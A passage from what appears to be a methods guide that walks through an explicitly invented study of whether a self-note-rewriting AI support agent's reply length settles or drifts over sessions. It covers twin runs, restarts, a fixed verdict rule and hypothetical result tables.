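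**The score has reached its limit.** The trading agents that stayed at zero drift for 30 steps had the best possible score, so small changes in their reasoning could not show up in it. Harder probes that start the agent near the middle of the scale leave room for the score to move in both directions. In the known-answer check, the simulated walks must have the same limits as the real score.

### A constructed study of a note-keeping agent

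The following study and its numbers are invented. An AI support agent answers 50 customer emails in each session, then rewrites its notes on how to reply. The experimenters want to know whether the average length of its replies settles.

In the pilot, the experimenters start ten copies from the same notes and edit the notes of five to ask for replies 50 words longer. After ten sessions, the gap in reply length between the two groups has shrunk from 50 words to 35, with a standard error of about 9. The best estimate of the relaxation time is 28 sessions, but the data are consistent with anything from 9 sessions to no pull at all. Apart from variation that all copies share, reply length changes by about 5 words from one session to the next. The experimenters choose a horizon of 140 sessions, five times the estimated relaxation time.

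For the main runs, they write 20 versions of the starting notes, asking for lengths from 150 to 250 words, and start two copies (twins) from each. All 40 copies get the same emails in the same order. Another 20 copies have frozen notes, and 20 more each get the emails in their own random order.

For the restarts, the experimenters save the state of one twin from each pair at session 100 and load it into two new copies. They edit one copy's notes to ask for 50 more words, then follow both copies for 40 sessions.

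The verdict follows a rule fixed in advance. It is "settled" if the variance between twins ends at less than half of what a random walk would produce, less than half of the starting differences remain, and the gap after a push closes by more than half. It is "wandering" if none of these conditions holds, and "undetermined" if only some do. With bell-shaped noise, the rule correctly classifies about 99% of studies in which the relaxation time is 28 sessions and 91% of those in which the lengths follow a random walk. Nearly all the others come out as undetermined. With a relaxation time of 100 sessions, 86% of studies come out as undetermined, which is the right result because the runs cover only 1.4 relaxation times.

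The table gives two possible sets of results. The spread between twins is the standard deviation of copies that share a start.

| Measurement | Expected in a random walk | Results if lengths return | Results if lengths spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between twins, session 70 | 42 words | 15 words | 44 words |
| Spread between twins, session 140 | 59 words | 17 words | 56 words |
| Share of starting differences that remains | 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
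| Gap 20 sessions after the push | 50 words | 19 words | 52 words |
| Gap 40 sessions after the push | 50 words | 8 words | 47 words |

*If lengths return*, the verdict is that reply length settles in one region. The restarts give a relaxation time of 21 sessions, with an interval from 12 to 35, so the runs cover more than six relaxation times. The average length in the 40 main copies did rise by 12 words between sessions 80 and 100. But it also rose by 11 words in the frozen copies and not at all in the shuffled ones, so the cause was a batch of emails that needed longer answers.

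The verdict covers only reply length. For the content of the notes, the answer is "undetermined", because when the experimenters embed the notes, the spread between twins levels off at half the ceiling under one embedding model but is still growing under another. Rare jumps are also possible. The 40 copies completed 5,600 sessions without a jump, but the rate could still be 0.05% per session, which would give an agent about a 40% chance of jumping within 1,000 sessions.

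*If lengths spread*, the experimenters conclude that reply length wanders over 140 sessions. The final spread between twins rules out relaxation times shorter than about 190 sessions. Diffusion and directed drift have the same letter in three of the four columns, so the experimenters also check the average change. It is −4 words with a standard error of 9, which shows no sign of a common direction. The frozen copies do not spread this way, so the wandering comes from rewriting the notes.
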